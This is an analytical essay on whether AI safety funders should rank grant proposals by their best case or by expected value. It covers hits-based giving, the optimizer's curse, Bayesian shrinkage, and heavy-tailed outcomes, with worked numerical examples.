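# Judging AI safety projects by their best case or by their expected value

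## What ranking by best case means and who does it

Philanthropists who fund AI safety pay for technical research on getting AI systems to do what people intend (alignment), work on the laws, standards and institutions that govern AI (governance), and training for people to do either. They turn down many proposals, and they seldom have the data to forecast what a project will achieve. One way to choose among proposals is best-case ranking, which orders projects by how much good each would do if it fully succeeded. Expected value, a standard from decision theory, also counts how likely that success is and what happens if the project falls short. The two rankings often agree, but when they differ, a funder who ranks by best case can end up paying for the wrong projects.

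Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It was on track to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. A typical grant there now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it, so the decision depends heavily on how that grantmaker judges the project.

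### The terms, and an example with three projects

The expected value of a project is the sum of all its possible outcomes, good and bad, each multiplied by its probability. If the outcomes have values v₁, v₂ and so on, and probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on that add up to 1, then

expected value = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + …

*Be more ambitious*, a guide from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives a simple example of expected value. A 10% chance of saving 200 lives is worth 20 lives in expectation, so it beats a 90% chance of saving 10, which is worth 9. A single gamble on the 200 lives would save either 200 people or none. The 20 is an average over many such gambles, useful for comparing options.

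A project's best case is what it would achieve if it fully succeeded. The base rate is how often projects of the same kind have succeeded in the past. It is a sensible starting point for estimating a probability, because people's hopes for themselves can differ widely from it. For example, 80,000 Hours cites a survey in which more than 75% of players in the top division of American college basketball expected to play professionally, though only 2% did. A project's sign is positive if it does more good than harm and negative if it does more harm than good. A portfolio is all the projects a funder backs. As long as the good that separate projects do simply adds up, a portfolio's expected value is the sum of its projects' expected values.

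The table compares three projects that cost the same. Any probability not shown is the chance that the project fails and changes nothing, which counts as an outcome of zero.

| Project | Possible outcomes, in units of good | Expected value | Best case | Chance of best case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% chance of 10 | 9 | 10 | 90% |
| B | 1% chance of 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| C | 2% chance of 1,000, 3% chance of −1,000 | −10 | 1,000 | 2% |

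The expected value of C is 0.02 × 1,000 − 0.03 × 1,000 = −10. A funder who maximises expected value picks B, just ahead of A, and would turn C down even if it cost nothing. A funder who ranks by best case puts B and C level at the top, with A far behind. If that funder breaks the tie by choosing the project likelier to reach its best case, they pick C, the only project on the list that does more harm than good in expectation. A funder who weights good outcomes by their probabilities but ignores losses would still rank C first, with a score of 20 against 10 for B and 9 for A.

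Best-case ranking correctly puts B first here. B is a slightly better use of the money than A, and a funder who insisted on probable success would never have considered it. But if B's chance of success is 0.8% rather than 1%, its expected value drops to 8 and A becomes the better choice. Hardly anyone can tell 0.8% from 1% for a kind of project that nobody has tried before. Best-case ranking would still put B first if its chance were 0.01%, even though its expected value would then be only a tenth of a unit.

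### What funders say they do

In *Hits-Based Giving*, its current public explanation of its approach to risk, Coefficient Giving says it aims to maximise expected value, with no built-in preference for safe or risky grants. It does not claim to rank by best case, and would consider a $1 million grant that was certain to prevent 500 early deaths exactly as promising as one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and otherwise no effect.

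Coefficient Giving calculates the expected value of some grants. Its *Cost-Effectiveness* sets a minimum return of about 2,000 units of value per dollar, where one unit is the benefit of giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. A near-certain return of 3,000 meets that minimum, as does a 10% chance of 30,000. One example is a grant for a team with a cheap portable scanner for lead in paint. For the grant to matter, regulatory bodies had to validate the scanner, national regulators had to use it where lead paint was a serious problem, and that use had to reduce the lead in paint on the market. Coefficient Giving assigned each step a probability and multiplied to get an expected cut of 0.16% in the world's lead burden. That is about 23,000 years of healthy life for $350,000, or a return of around 6,500 per dollar.

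That example comes from global health, where Coefficient Giving considers its methods most developed. Alignment and governance projects seldom target a harm that has been measured the way the burden of a disease has. For grants in general, Coefficient Giving says it would ideally assign a probability to every outcome, but in practice it often approximates this by considering the impact if a project reached all its long-term goals and the damage if the project turned out to be badly misguided. It then looks for projects where even partial success would be worth a lot and the worst case is acceptable.

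This is much better than ranking by best case alone. In the three-project example, considering the worst case would immediately distinguish C from B. It would not help much in choosing between A and B, since neither has an outcome worse than failure and the two scenarios carry no probabilities. Coefficient Giving does describe a few other ways to account for probability. It asks whether a project has a tractable path to its goal, it favours people with strong track records, and its grant investigators forecast the odds of success and check those forecasts later. How much weight the odds get relative to a very large best case is a matter of judgement in each grant.

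Much of the appeal of best cases comes from hits-based giving, which means funding many projects that will probably fail in the hope that a few very large successes will make up for the rest. Coefficient Giving gives four reasons for it. First, philanthropists answer to neither voters nor shareholders, so they can back unproven ideas and wait decades for results. Second, philanthropy seems similar to venture capital, where a few investments produce most of the returns. Third, ideas with strong evidence and wide appeal probably have funding already, which leaves odd and uncertain ones short of money. Fourth, fairly modest sums have sometimes led to enormous changes. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for agricultural research that led to the Green Revolution, the rise in crop yields that by common estimate saved about a billion people from starvation. Katharine McCormick funded the research behind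 the contraceptive pill when the medical establishment largely shunned it. The March of Dimes, an American charity, backed Jonas Salk's work on the first effective polio vaccine despite other scientists' doubts.

Coefficient Giving argues that a portfolio with one such success and many failures would probably still do very well per dollar. That is plausible, but it depends on how many failures there were for each success, which a list of famous successes doesn't show. Coefficient Giving's examples from its own grantmaking are also limited, because none of the successes or disappointments it lists is an AI safety grant. The successes include early support for David Baker's work on protein design, which later won a Nobel Prize, and campaigns that drew cage-free pledges from more than 2,700 companies. The disappointments include gene-drive research against malaria that has not yet saved a life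 and pandemic-preparedness advocacy that did not bring in most of the public money hoped for.

In the same explanation, Coefficient Giving says it suspects that its models and intuitions are "more often optimistic than pessimistic", and that failed bets can have real downsides. For these practical reasons, it accepts that it should sometimes prefer a lower-risk grant even when a riskier one has the higher expected value on paper. In the example above, a small allowance for optimism is enough to move the money from B to A.

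The current text draws on a bolder essay from 2016, in which Open Philanthropy said it was open to work that was more than 90% likely to fail, provided the expected value was high enough. It listed seeking a high probability of success among the habits it did not want. It described the best plausible case as a "proxy for importance" and said that it had largely judged importance that way so far. It used the worst plausible case to judge how cautiously to proceed and how hard to look for counterarguments. It also tested its own rules, saying that any principle that would systematically discourage the biggest imaginable hits was probably a bad fit. A strict demand for evidence fails that test, and a strict demand for a decent base rate might also fail it if taken literally, since the biggest hits often have few precedents.

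The 2016 essay was more careful than the current list on two points. First, its third historical example was the conservative legal movement in the United States, where the current list has polio, and Open Philanthropy noted that it had chosen its examples for the size of their impact, leaving open whether the impact was good. Readers will disagree about whether a movement that changed American law did good, and few will disagree about a polio vaccine, so the substitution makes it easier to forget that a large effect may not be a good one. Second, Open Philanthropy raised survivorship bias in a footnote and replied that these philanthropists did not come from a huge pool, since each would probably have been on a short list of the prominent funders in their field. The reply helps a little, because it limits the number of funders one would have to check, but each of them may have paid for any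 number of failed projects.

Smaller AI safety funds reason in much the same way. One example is the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, or ARM Fund. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that some managers of the older Long-Term Future Fund planned to continue making grants there after closing that fund in August 2026. According to ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process*, the fund will support work with a high risk of failure if success could be very valuable, such as a niche policy proposal that governments may ignore completely or may adopt at national level. The fund compares itself to a venture capital firm, but says that an investor in a failed startup usually loses no more than the stake, while a bad grant can do harm, for instance by speeding up AI progress or making dangerous AI look safe. It therefore tries to screen out grants with too high a probability of large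 harm. Its managers score applications from −5 to +5, a scale that leaves room for harm in a way that a best-case estimate does not. They approve applications whose average score passes a threshold, likely between 2.5 and 3.

The Transformative AI Fund is the successor to the Long-Term Future Fund. EA Funds, which runs it, expects most of the fund's grants to achieve little or nothing and the occasional "home run" to make up for the rest. It suggests that donors who disagree may have good reason not to give.

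### Three practices that share a name

Funders and their critics use "hits-based" to mean at least three things, and an argument for one does not necessarily support the others.

In its plainest sense, ranking by best case means maximising expected value when outcomes are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few extreme outcomes make up much of the total. Coefficient Giving says it aims to do this. A funder who does so will often choose projects that will probably fail, but still weighs every outcome by its probability, and will choose a project that is likely to succeed if it has the higher expected value.

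Ranking options by their best case is a shortcut for ranking them by expected value, and 80,000 Hours explains it unusually clearly in its advice to people choosing a career. It suggests that they list their options, change or remove any that might do serious harm, then seriously consider the one with the best outcome if things go really well. The argument is that outcomes in fields such as research and entrepreneurship are so skewed that much of an option's expected value comes from its upside, weighted by likelihood. 80,000 Hours concedes that a very promising option will probably look worse on further investigation, and that focusing on upsides works only where the potential for good is much larger than the potential for harm.

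It also defines "really well" as the top 5% or 10% of possible outcomes. This matters because averaging over a fixed share of outcomes makes the ranking depend partly on each project's chance of success, which the question "what if this fully succeeded?" ignores. If one averages over the best 5% of outcomes, project A scores 10 and project B scores 200, because B's 1% chance of 1,000 makes up a fifth of that 5%. If B's chance of success were only 0.01%, its score would fall to 2, below A's.

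The remaining practice is maximising the chance of at least one great success. Hunter, Saini and Zaman (2017), in *Picking Winners*, gave it a formal statement for startups, where a win means that another company buys the startup or that it lists on the stock market. They suggest that the same problem faces a drug company that needs one successful drug or a film studio that needs one blockbuster. If the projects succeed or fail independently, the chance of at least one win is

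1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

The formula does not include the size of a win or the size of a loss. A hundred independent projects like B have a 63% chance of producing at least one great success and a combined expected value of 1,000 units. A hundred like C have an 87% chance, but their combined expected value is −1,000 units.

Even when no project can do harm, maximizing the expected number of successes and maximizing the chance of at least one can favor different choices if projects' outcomes are correlated. Suppose two projects each have a 10% chance of success but rest on the same assumption, so that they succeed or fail together. Funding both gives an expected 0.2 successes and a 10% chance of at least one. Replacing one with an unrelated project that has an 8% chance lowers the expected number to 0.18 but raises the chance of at least one to about 17%. A funder who wants the most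 good in total should keep the original pair, while a funder who wants to avoid having no successes should make the swap. The difference may be small in more realistic models. *Probabilistic Modeling of Venture Capital Portfolio Outliers* (2026) compares a portfolio concentrated on AI companies, California and repeat founders with a selective but more varied one. Both have the same expected number of unicorns, startups worth at least a billion dollars. The varied portfolio is marginally less likely to have none, and has slightly fewer on average when it has any.

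Donors face the same choice. In *Most donors get risk wrong* (2026), the donation adviser Lewars points out that someone who makes five direct grants, each with a 4% chance of a big success, has an 82% chance of getting none. Lewars recommends spreading money over many more grants, often through a fund. A commenter asked why a donor should not give everything to the option with the highest expected value. The commenter has a point if the good from separate grants adds up and every grant is equally promising, because spreading the money then changes the odds of disappointment but not the expected total. Lewars would still spread the money in that case. However, if one working solution to an alignment problem would make all further solutions redundant, the value of the projects no longer adds up, and maximising expected value means maximising the chance of at least one success.

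Using the best case as a shortcut for expected value raises the most doubts, and it might distort a portfolio in three ways. A funder who picks the highest of many uncertain estimates will tend to pick one that is too high, an effect called the optimizer's curse. A funder who ignores the probability of success will rate a one-in-a-hundred chance and a one-in-a-million chance of the same benefit equally. And a funder who ignores losses may give the top rank to a project that does more harm than good.

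## Why the highest estimate tends to disappoint

A funder can estimate every project's expected value without systematic error and still overrate the project that ranks highest. Smith and Winkler (2006) proved in *The optimizer's curse* that someone who always picks the option with the highest estimate should expect disappointment on average.

Smith and Winkler use "true value" to mean the expected value that someone would calculate for an option with unlimited time, money and computing power. A real estimate might come from a few weeks of work. If project B in the earlier example really has a 1% chance of producing 1,000 units, its true value is 10 whether or not it succeeds, and nobody should be surprised when it probably fails. The disappointment that Smith and Winkler describe comes from getting the 1% wrong. A hits-based funder who expects most grants to fail is no safer from it than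 anyone else, because the successes will be rarer or smaller than the funder expected.

### Why the gap cannot be negative on average

Suppose a funder compares several projects. Write μ for a project's true value and V for the funder's estimate of it, which is the true value plus some noise. The noise averages zero for every project, so the estimates are unbiased. The funder picks the project with the highest estimate, which we can label c for chosen. Label the project with the highest true value b for best. The two may be the same project. Then

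V_c − μ_c ≥ V_c − μ_b ≥ V_b − μ_b

The first inequality holds because the best project is worth at least as much as the chosen one. The second holds because the chosen project has at least as high an estimate as the best one. The last term averages zero over the noise, since the estimate for project b is unbiased and noise doesn't affect which project is truly best. The first term is the funder's disappointment, so it must average zero or more. It averages exactly zero only if the highest estimate always belongs to the best project.

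*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) sets out the argument in this form. The argument holds even if the noise is not normally distributed, is larger for some projects than for others, or is not independent between projects.

The size of the disappointment depends partly on how many options are compared. In Smith and Winkler's simplest case, three options all have a true value of zero, and the noise in the estimates is normal with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of one. The highest of the three estimates then averages 0.85, all of which is disappointment because every option is worth nothing. The average is 0.56 with two options, 1.03 with four, 1.54 with ten and about two with thirty. A funder who reads more proposals therefore has more chances to find both good ones and ones that only look good.

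Three identical options are the worst case, because even perfect estimates could not help the funder choose. Smith and Winkler also looked at three options whose true values are evenly spaced. An error in their simulation made the disappointment figures wrong, and their 2007 correction gives new ones. The table shows some of the original and corrected figures, with all distances measured in standard deviations of the noise.

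| Distance between neighbouring true values | Disappointment, as first published | Disappointment, corrected | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

On the original figures, the problem would almost disappear once options differed by a little more than the noise. On the corrected figures, a funder who picks the best option almost three times out of four still overestimates it by about half a standard deviation. The original figures are still in circulation, including in Ben-Haim's notes.

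Shared errors make the curse weaker. Smith and Winkler give the example of several strategies for one research project that are all estimated using the same probability of technical success. If that probability is too high, every estimate is too high, but no strategy gains an advantage over the others. Many AI safety proposals depend on the same guess about how likely an AI catastrophe is, so a mistake in that guess will not much distort the choice among them. But it can easily distort a comparison between AI safety and another cause, because too high a guess raises only the AI safety estimate.

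The curse also affects funders who never pick a single winner. A commenter in the discussion of *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) describes a more general version, the satisficer's curse, which arises whenever someone accepts an option because its estimate is above a threshold. Coefficient Giving's minimum return and ARM Fund's average score are both such thresholds. Companies that test changes to their websites have the same problem when they use one experiment both to choose a change and to measure its effect. Mudd and colleagues (2025) found that the resulting bias is larger when the noise or the threshold is higher, and smaller when the true effect is large.

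### Moving estimates towards the average

A funder can choose well and still be disappointed. In a blog post also called *The optimizer's curse*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) says the problem is that a naive estimate of the chosen option's value is too optimistic. If all estimates are equally noisy and the projects come from the same class, the project with the highest estimate is still the best bet. But a funder who takes that estimate at face value may spend too much in total or prefer the project to a safe alternative that is better. The ranking itself goes wrong when some estimates are noisier than others.

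Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as one piece of evidence and combine it with what the funder knew beforehand about projects of that kind. That prior knowledge takes the form of a probability distribution, which statisticians call a prior. The calculation is easy if both the prior and the noise are normal. Let m be the average true value in the class, t the standard deviation of true values within it, and s the standard deviation of the noise. Across the class, estimates vary both because projects differ (variance t²) and because evaluators make errors (variance s²). On average, only the first part of the variation is real, so a project's expected true value given its estimate V is

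m + [t² / (t² + s²)] × (V − m)

The fraction in brackets is how much of an estimate's distance from the average the funder should believe. It is close to one when the noise is small compared with the real differences between projects, and close to zero when the noise is much larger than those differences. Statisticians call this adjustment toward the average "shrinkage".

In a class of projects whose true values have mean m = 10 and standard deviation t = 10, project D has an estimate of 60, but it is a speculative idea and the noise is 30. The estimate's distance from the mean is multiplied by 100 / (100 + 900) = 0.1, so D's expected value is 10 + 0.1 × 50 = 15. Project E has an estimate of 25, but it resembles earlier work and the noise is 5. Its fraction is 100 / (100 + 25) = 0.8, so its expected value is 10 + 0.8 × 15 = 22. E therefore has the higher expected value, although its estimate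 is less than half of D's. D would need an estimate of 130 to match it.

Ranking by the adjusted figures removes the average disappointment, because the funder's choice depends only on the estimates and each adjusted figure is already the average true value of a project with those estimates. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) adds a short proof that the adjustment also leads to better choices on average, unless both methods always pick the same project. Both results depend on the funder having the right m, t and s.

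Gelman wrote the post after reading a blogger's explainer, which simulated a charity evaluator's choices. In the basic version, the evaluator studies 30 charities whose true effects average zero with a standard deviation of 100 lives per million dollars, and the errors have a standard deviation of 50. Over 10,000 runs, the evaluator typically overestimated the top charity by about 50 lives, or roughly 25%. The formula gives the same result, since a fraction of 0.8 means the top estimate is on average 1.25 times the truth. The evaluator still picked the best charity in slightly more than half of the runs.

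The blogger then made half of the charities speculative. Their true effects came from the same distribution as the others', but the errors in their estimates were four times as large. In 93% of runs the highest estimate belonged to a speculative charity, and most of the time a well-studied charity would have been a better choice. An evaluator who ignored the speculative charities saved nearly twice as many lives as one who took the highest estimate. Shrinkage did better than either. It multiplied speculative estimates by 0.2 and the others by 0.8, so a speculative charity had to look four times as good as a well-studied one to compete.

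These results do not show that speculative charities are worse, because the blogger assumed that the two groups were equally good. A funder who thinks that speculative projects vary more in true value should use a larger t for them and discount them less. If both t and s are four times as large, the fraction stays the same. The case for shrinking AI safety estimates heavily therefore depends on whether the errors in this field are large compared with the real differences between projects.

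In a 2007 paper, Gelman, Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu studied this problem in plans with decisions at several later stages. If a planner assumes at each stage that the better-looking option is better, the small overestimates inflate the estimated value of the whole plan. A research programme has this structure if a funder values it partly for the follow-up grants it would make possible.

### Why best-case figures suffer more

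An estimate of how good a project might be if things go well combines how good the project seems on average, V, with how far above that the evaluator thinks it could plausibly turn out. The less the evaluator knows, the larger this second quantity is. If the best case is two standard deviations above the average estimate, it equals V + 2s, where s is the standard deviation, so ranking projects by their best case favors those that are hard to evaluate.

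The table adds a third project, F, which has an average estimate of 10 and as much noise as D.

| Project | Estimate | Noise | Best case, V + 2s | Expected value after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 60 | 30 | 120 | 15 |
| E | 25 | 5 | 35 | 22 |
| F | 10 | 30 | 70 | 10 |

Nothing about F suggests that it is better than average, yet its best case is twice that of E. Suppose the funder studies F closely, cuts the noise to 5 and confirms the estimate of 10. F's best case falls from 70 to 20, although the funder has learned nothing bad about it. Ranking projects by their best case therefore rewards applicants for leaving their proposals vague.

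Shrinking the estimates first reduces the problem but does not remove it. After shrinkage, the remaining uncertainty is about 9.5 for D and F and 4.5 for E. Adding twice those amounts to the expected values gives 34 for D, 31 for E and 29 for F. The scores are close together, but D ranks first again because the funder knows less about it than about E.

A commenter on Luke Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with ten boxes of coins. One box is reliably labeled 50. The other nine are labeled 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54, but these labels could be off by as much as 19 in either direction, and each of the nine boxes actually holds 45 coins. Someone who goes by the labels takes the box marked 60 and gets five fewer coins than the reliably labeled box holds. Ranking by best case is worse still, because even the box marked 36 could hold 55 coins, so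 all nine worse boxes rank above the better one.

Another commenter on Muehlhauser's post notes that some search algorithms add a bonus for uncertainty when choosing what to examine next, since a poorly understood option may turn out to be excellent. The commenter would use that rule to decide where to look, then penalise any remaining uncertainty when making the final choice. A funder following this approach would use best cases to choose which proposals to examine more closely, but not which to fund.

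### When a very high estimate deserves belief

The shrinkage formula assumes that true values follow a normal distribution, in which extremely good projects practically never occur. Advocates of hits-based giving believe that such projects do occur in their field. If true values are heavy-tailed and estimation errors are not, a very high estimate probably comes from a very good project, because errors that large are much rarer than projects that good.

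Eric Neyman (2023), in *How much do you believe your results?*, simulates 2,000 interventions whose true quality and measurement noise are normally distributed with the same spread. On average, half of an estimate's distance from the mean is then noise. One commenter objects that such results require the noise to be about as large as the real differences between interventions. If the best intervention is ten standard deviations better than the average, ordinary noise will hardly affect anyone's view of it.

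Tom Cunningham (2024), in *Too Much Good News is Bad News*, explains a result called Tweedie's formula that covers both situations. If the noise is normal, the expected true value of a project with estimate V is

V + s² × (slope of log f at V)

where f describes how common estimates of each size are. The slope is negative wherever higher estimates are rarer, so the second term is a discount. For a normal class the slope gets steeper the further V is from the average, and the result is the shrinkage formula above. In a heavy-tailed class, the slope flattens out. Suppose the frequency of estimates falls in proportion to V to the power −2.5, and the noise is 30 as before. The discount is then about 2,250 / V. An estimate of 300 loses 7.5, and an estimate of 3,000 loses less than one. In the normal class with m = 10 and t = 10, the same two estimates would shrink to 39 and 309.

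Much therefore depends on which tail is heavier. Cunningham also describes the reverse case, in which large errors are more common than large true values. Beyond a certain point, a higher estimate is then worse news, because it is more likely to be a mistake. An online experiment that shows a 2% improvement with a margin of 1% is persuasive, but if it shows a 50% improvement with the same margin, somebody probably set it up wrongly. The real effects of such changes are heavy-tailed and the sampling noise is normal, but errors in running the experiment have a heavier tail than either.

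Errors probably have heavy tails even in careful work. Bailey (2016) compared 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities in medicine, physics and other sciences. Measurements of the same quantity disagreed by five standard deviations up to 100,000 times as often as naively expected. The disagreements often came close to a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no average.

Forecasts of what a grant will achieve are much less certain than physical measurements, and evaluators often make them by multiplying guesses. Coefficient Giving's estimate for the lead scanner multiplied the probabilities of three steps. If each probability had been double the true value, the estimate would have been eight times too high. When errors multiply like this, their distribution also has a heavy tail.

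Suppose the true value of a typical project differs from the median for its class by a factor of ten, a typical estimate is wrong by a factor of ten, and both distributions are normal on a logarithmic scale. A project estimated at 1,000 times the median value then has an expected value of about 120 times the median, or roughly an eighth of the estimate. For a project estimated at 10,000 times the median, the expected value is about 380 times the median, or roughly a twenty-seventh of the estimate. The project with the higher estimate is still the better choice, and both are far better than the median project, so advocates of hits-based giving are right that such projects deserve attention. But higher estimates need proportionally larger discounts.

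### Whether anyone can supply the prior

Muehlhauser, who later worked at Open Philanthropy, called the Bayesian solution "rather straightforward". The post opens with an imagined example in which Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, is sceptical of a complex analysis that gives work on AI risk an astronomical expected value. Muehlhauser concludes that some scepticism is justified and should be applied by combining the analysis with a suitable prior.

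Christian Smith, who had spent about two and a half years at GiveWell and led work on its main cost-effectiveness analyses, thought this remedy far too easy. Smith's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) argues that it works for an organisation with plenty of data on both what it expected from past projects and what they delivered. A drug company, for instance, can see from such records that its forecasts were inflated. Effective altruists, who try to direct money and careers to wherever they do the most good, mostly choose among causes for which nobody has such records.

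The writer David Chapman coined the phrase "wrong-way reduction" for a tidy solution to a messy problem that requires something people do not have, and finding it is harder than solving the original problem. According to Christian Smith, the missing piece here is the prior. Some people fill the gap by treating all possibilities as equally likely, but ignorance about a question is no basis for choosing probabilities. Karnofsky proposed relying on an intuitive prior while avoiding explicit calculation. Smith replies that anyone able to draw such a prior could also calculate with it, and that Karnofsky is therefore really recommending ordinary critical thinking.

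Another worry is what Christian Smith calls hazy probabilities. Asked how likely it is that people now alive will see working computer emulations of human brains, Smith might answer 1 in 10,000, then 1 in 100, and then settle on 1 in 1,000. The answers feel about equally reasonable, but multiplying them by enormous benefits will give very different recommendations. If a funder compares many such estimates, some causes will rank highest only because the guesses about them happened to be high.

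The ranking of projects D and E depends on the prior. With t = 10, the expected values are 15 for D and 22 for E. With t = 20, they are about 25 for D and 24 for E. The ranking changes when t is just under 19. No one has measured how much AI safety projects differ in true value, so a funder could not rule out either value of t.

Christian Smith advises favouring options that look good under several models, funding some work that produces results soon enough to test those models, learning more about the subject, and making society better prepared for problems that nobody can forecast.

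The most persistent critic in the comments, who writes as kbog, replies that this is sensible advice for anyone making estimates, even someone who funds projects at random and so does not face the curse. kbog adds that counting how many models favour a project doesn't avoid the curse either, since the project with the highest count will tend to have had some luck, and that there is no reason to think unaided judgement would be wrong by less than an imperfect prior. Christian Smith accepts that Bayesian methods are correct in the abstract, but says the disagreement is about how many real problems allow the necessary quantities to be estimated. He points out that successful venture capitalists, with a lot of money at stake, seem to manage without such calculations. kbog, who had interned at a small venture capital firm, responds that such firms do use numerical estimates, though cruder ones,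 and never mentioned correcting for the curse. The exchange settles little, because investors may do without a correction either because it would not help them or because nobody has tried it.

Another commenter makes Christian Smith's point more precise. Smith and Winkler's proof that shrinkage removes the disappointment works for any prior the funder holds, so it cannot show that the results will match the world. A small version of the commenter's coin example illustrates this. Eight of nine coins are fair, and the ninth is known to land heads 60% of the time. The evaluator wants the coin that lands heads most often, but does not know that the eight are fair and considers every possible bias equally likely. The evaluator flips each of the eight twice. If a coin lands heads both times, the evaluator puts its chance of heads at 75% and prefers it to the 60% coin. There is a 90% chance that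 at least one fair coin will do this, so the evaluator picks the best coin only 10% of the time, slightly less often than by choosing at random.

Kbog replies that the evaluator's prior is at fault and that the remedy is a better prior. This is true, but it means that the remedy is only as good as the prior. In the example, the evaluator sets t too high and so assumes that the options vary more than they do. Funders who believe that the best AI safety projects are hundreds of times better than the average one would make the same mistake if the real difference were smaller.

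On balance, the replies are right about the direction of the adjustment, and Christian Smith is right about its size. A funder who ranks by raw estimates still needs a prior, because the shrinkage formula gives the raw estimate only if t is unlimited or the noise is zero, and neither can be true of AI safety grants. Some discount for noisier estimates is therefore better than none. Coefficient Giving applies a rough version of this discount when it occasionally prefers a lower-risk grant to one that looks better on paper. But a discount calculated to two decimal places mostly reflects the funder's guesses about t and s.

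The difference in reliability between causes is also a concern. Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu showed in a 2012 paper that the top performer can predictably be the wrong choice when reliability varies enough. One commenter, citing the paper, worries that this applies to comparisons between AI safety research and cash transfers to poor households, whose short-term benefits are far better understood.

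GiveWell says in *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* that it already mostly deals with the optimiser's curse by adjusting important inputs sceptically, though it has not always done so. It plans to be more consistent and to check more often how far its results depend on uncertain inputs. The evidence that treating children for parasitic worms raises their adult incomes comes largely from follow-ups to a single study, and GiveWell has multiplied that study's effect by 0.13.

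Funders can also avoid specifying a prior. Ben-Haim suggests setting a minimum acceptable value and choosing the project whose estimate could be too high by the largest multiple of its noise without the project falling below that minimum. If the minimum is 15, the multiple is 1.5 for project D and 2 for project E, so the funder picks E. If the minimum is 20, it is 1.33 for D and 1 for E, so the funder picks D. The method needs no information about the class, but the choice depends on the minimum, and a higher minimum favours the noisier project.

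*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* describes a way to get an unbiased forecast without a prior. The evaluator makes two independent, unbiased estimates of each project, chooses a project using the first, and uses the second as its forecast. Because the second estimate played no part in the choice, it is right on average. However, the funder chooses with only half of the information. A grantmaker could do this by asking a colleague to score the chosen project without seeing the first score. This would work less well if both had read the same proposal, trusted the same experts and shared the same view of how AI will develop, since they would tend to make the same mistakes.

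## When ranking by the best case gives the right answer

Estimation errors are a reason to distrust the highest estimate, but best cases may still be a useful guide. A funder with little time can reasonably start by ranking projects by how much good they might do, as long as that ranking is close enough to the ranking by expected value. How close the two are depends on what happens when projects fall short, how much their chances of success differ, how their benefits combine, and whether the funder can stop paying partway.

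### Projects that succeed fully or do nothing

If a project either reaches its full goal or changes nothing, its expected value is p × B, where p is its chance of success and B is the value of its best case. When all projects have the same chance of success, ranking them by B gives the same order as ranking them by expected value, even if the funder doesn't know what that chance is.

The chances can also differ somewhat. Of two projects that cost the same, the one with the larger best case, B₁, has the higher expected value as long as

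p₂ / p₁ < B₁ / B₂

A project with a best case of 1,000 has a higher expected value than one with a best case of 100 unless the second is at least ten times as likely to succeed. There is also a limit to how much expected value can be lost by ranking projects by their best case. If the likeliest project in a pool is k times as likely to succeed as the least likely one, the project with the largest best case has at least 1/k of the highest expected value in the pool. If the chances range from 2% to 10%, that is at least a fifth. If they range from one in a million to one in ten, the limit is too weak to be useful.

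It also matters how quickly the chance of achieving the best case falls as the best case grows. If the chance halves each time the best case grows tenfold, expected value rises fivefold at each step, and the project with the largest best case is the right choice. If the chance falls tenfold at each step, all the projects have the same expected value, and ranking them by best case is uninformative. If it falls twentyfold, ranking by best case puts the projects in reverse order of expected value.

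Open Philanthropy's 2016 essay in effect relied on the first of these patterns. It argued that goals often turn out far more achievable than they look early on, and that best cases differ greatly between giving opportunities. If successes are rare anyway, a funder may as well aim for the most valuable ones. This argument is convincing when two equally able teams work on equally hard problems and one problem matters a hundred times more. It is less convincing when a best case is large only because the applicant has named a more distant goal. A team that studies deception in small AI models could describe its best case as a method that works, a method that every developer adopts, or the prevention of a catastrophe. The team would do the same work in all three cases, but it would be less likely to reach each successive goal, because each requires everything the previous one did and more.

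Partial success can also change the ranking. Suppose two projects each have a 10% chance of full success. The first is worth 100 if it fully succeeds and nothing otherwise, so its expected value is 10. The second is worth only 60 if it fully succeeds, but it also has a 50% chance of a partial success worth 20, so its expected value is 16. Research that trains people or leaves useful tools behind may well be like the second project.

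### How much of the value is in the tail

The case for best-case ranking is stronger if a few projects account for most of the good. The Pareto distribution is a common model of this. In it, the chance that a project's value exceeds x is proportional to x^−a, where a is the tail index. A smaller index means a heavier tail.

The share of the total that comes from the top fraction q of projects follows in two steps. The least valuable project in that top fraction is worth q^(−1/a) times the minimum value. The average project above any threshold is worth a / (a − 1) times the threshold, provided that a is greater than one. Multiplying q by the average value of the top projects and dividing by the average value of all projects gives

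share = q^(1 − 1/a)

| Tail index a | Share from top 10% | Share from top 1% | Share from top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22% | 5% | 1% |
| 2 | 32% | 10% | 3% |
| 1.7 | 39% | 15% | 6% |
| 1.16 | 73% | 53% | 39% |

A tail index of 1.16 corresponds to the rule that 20% of cases produce 80% of the total. With a tail that heavy, a funder who paid for everything except the top 1% of projects would lose more than half of the value. A funder who demands strong evidence or wide agreement could make this mistake if the best projects tend to lack both. At an index of 2, the same mistake would lose a tenth of the value, and a funder might lose more than that by being careless with ordinary projects. A funder therefore needs to know how heavy the tail is, and nobody has measured the index for AI safety grants.

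Outcomes can be heavy-tailed even when expected values are not. A thousand identical lottery tickets have very unequal outcomes, but they all have the same expected value. Venture capital may be somewhat like this. In *Do Venture Capitalists Beat Random Allocation?*, Knicker, Bouchaud and Benzaquen (2026) found that investors' results look largely like those of random choice within constraints. If grants are similar, a heavy tail is a reason to fund many projects and avoid strict filters, but not to trust anyone's ranking. A funder choosing at random would need about 230 grants for a 90% chance of including one from the top 1%.

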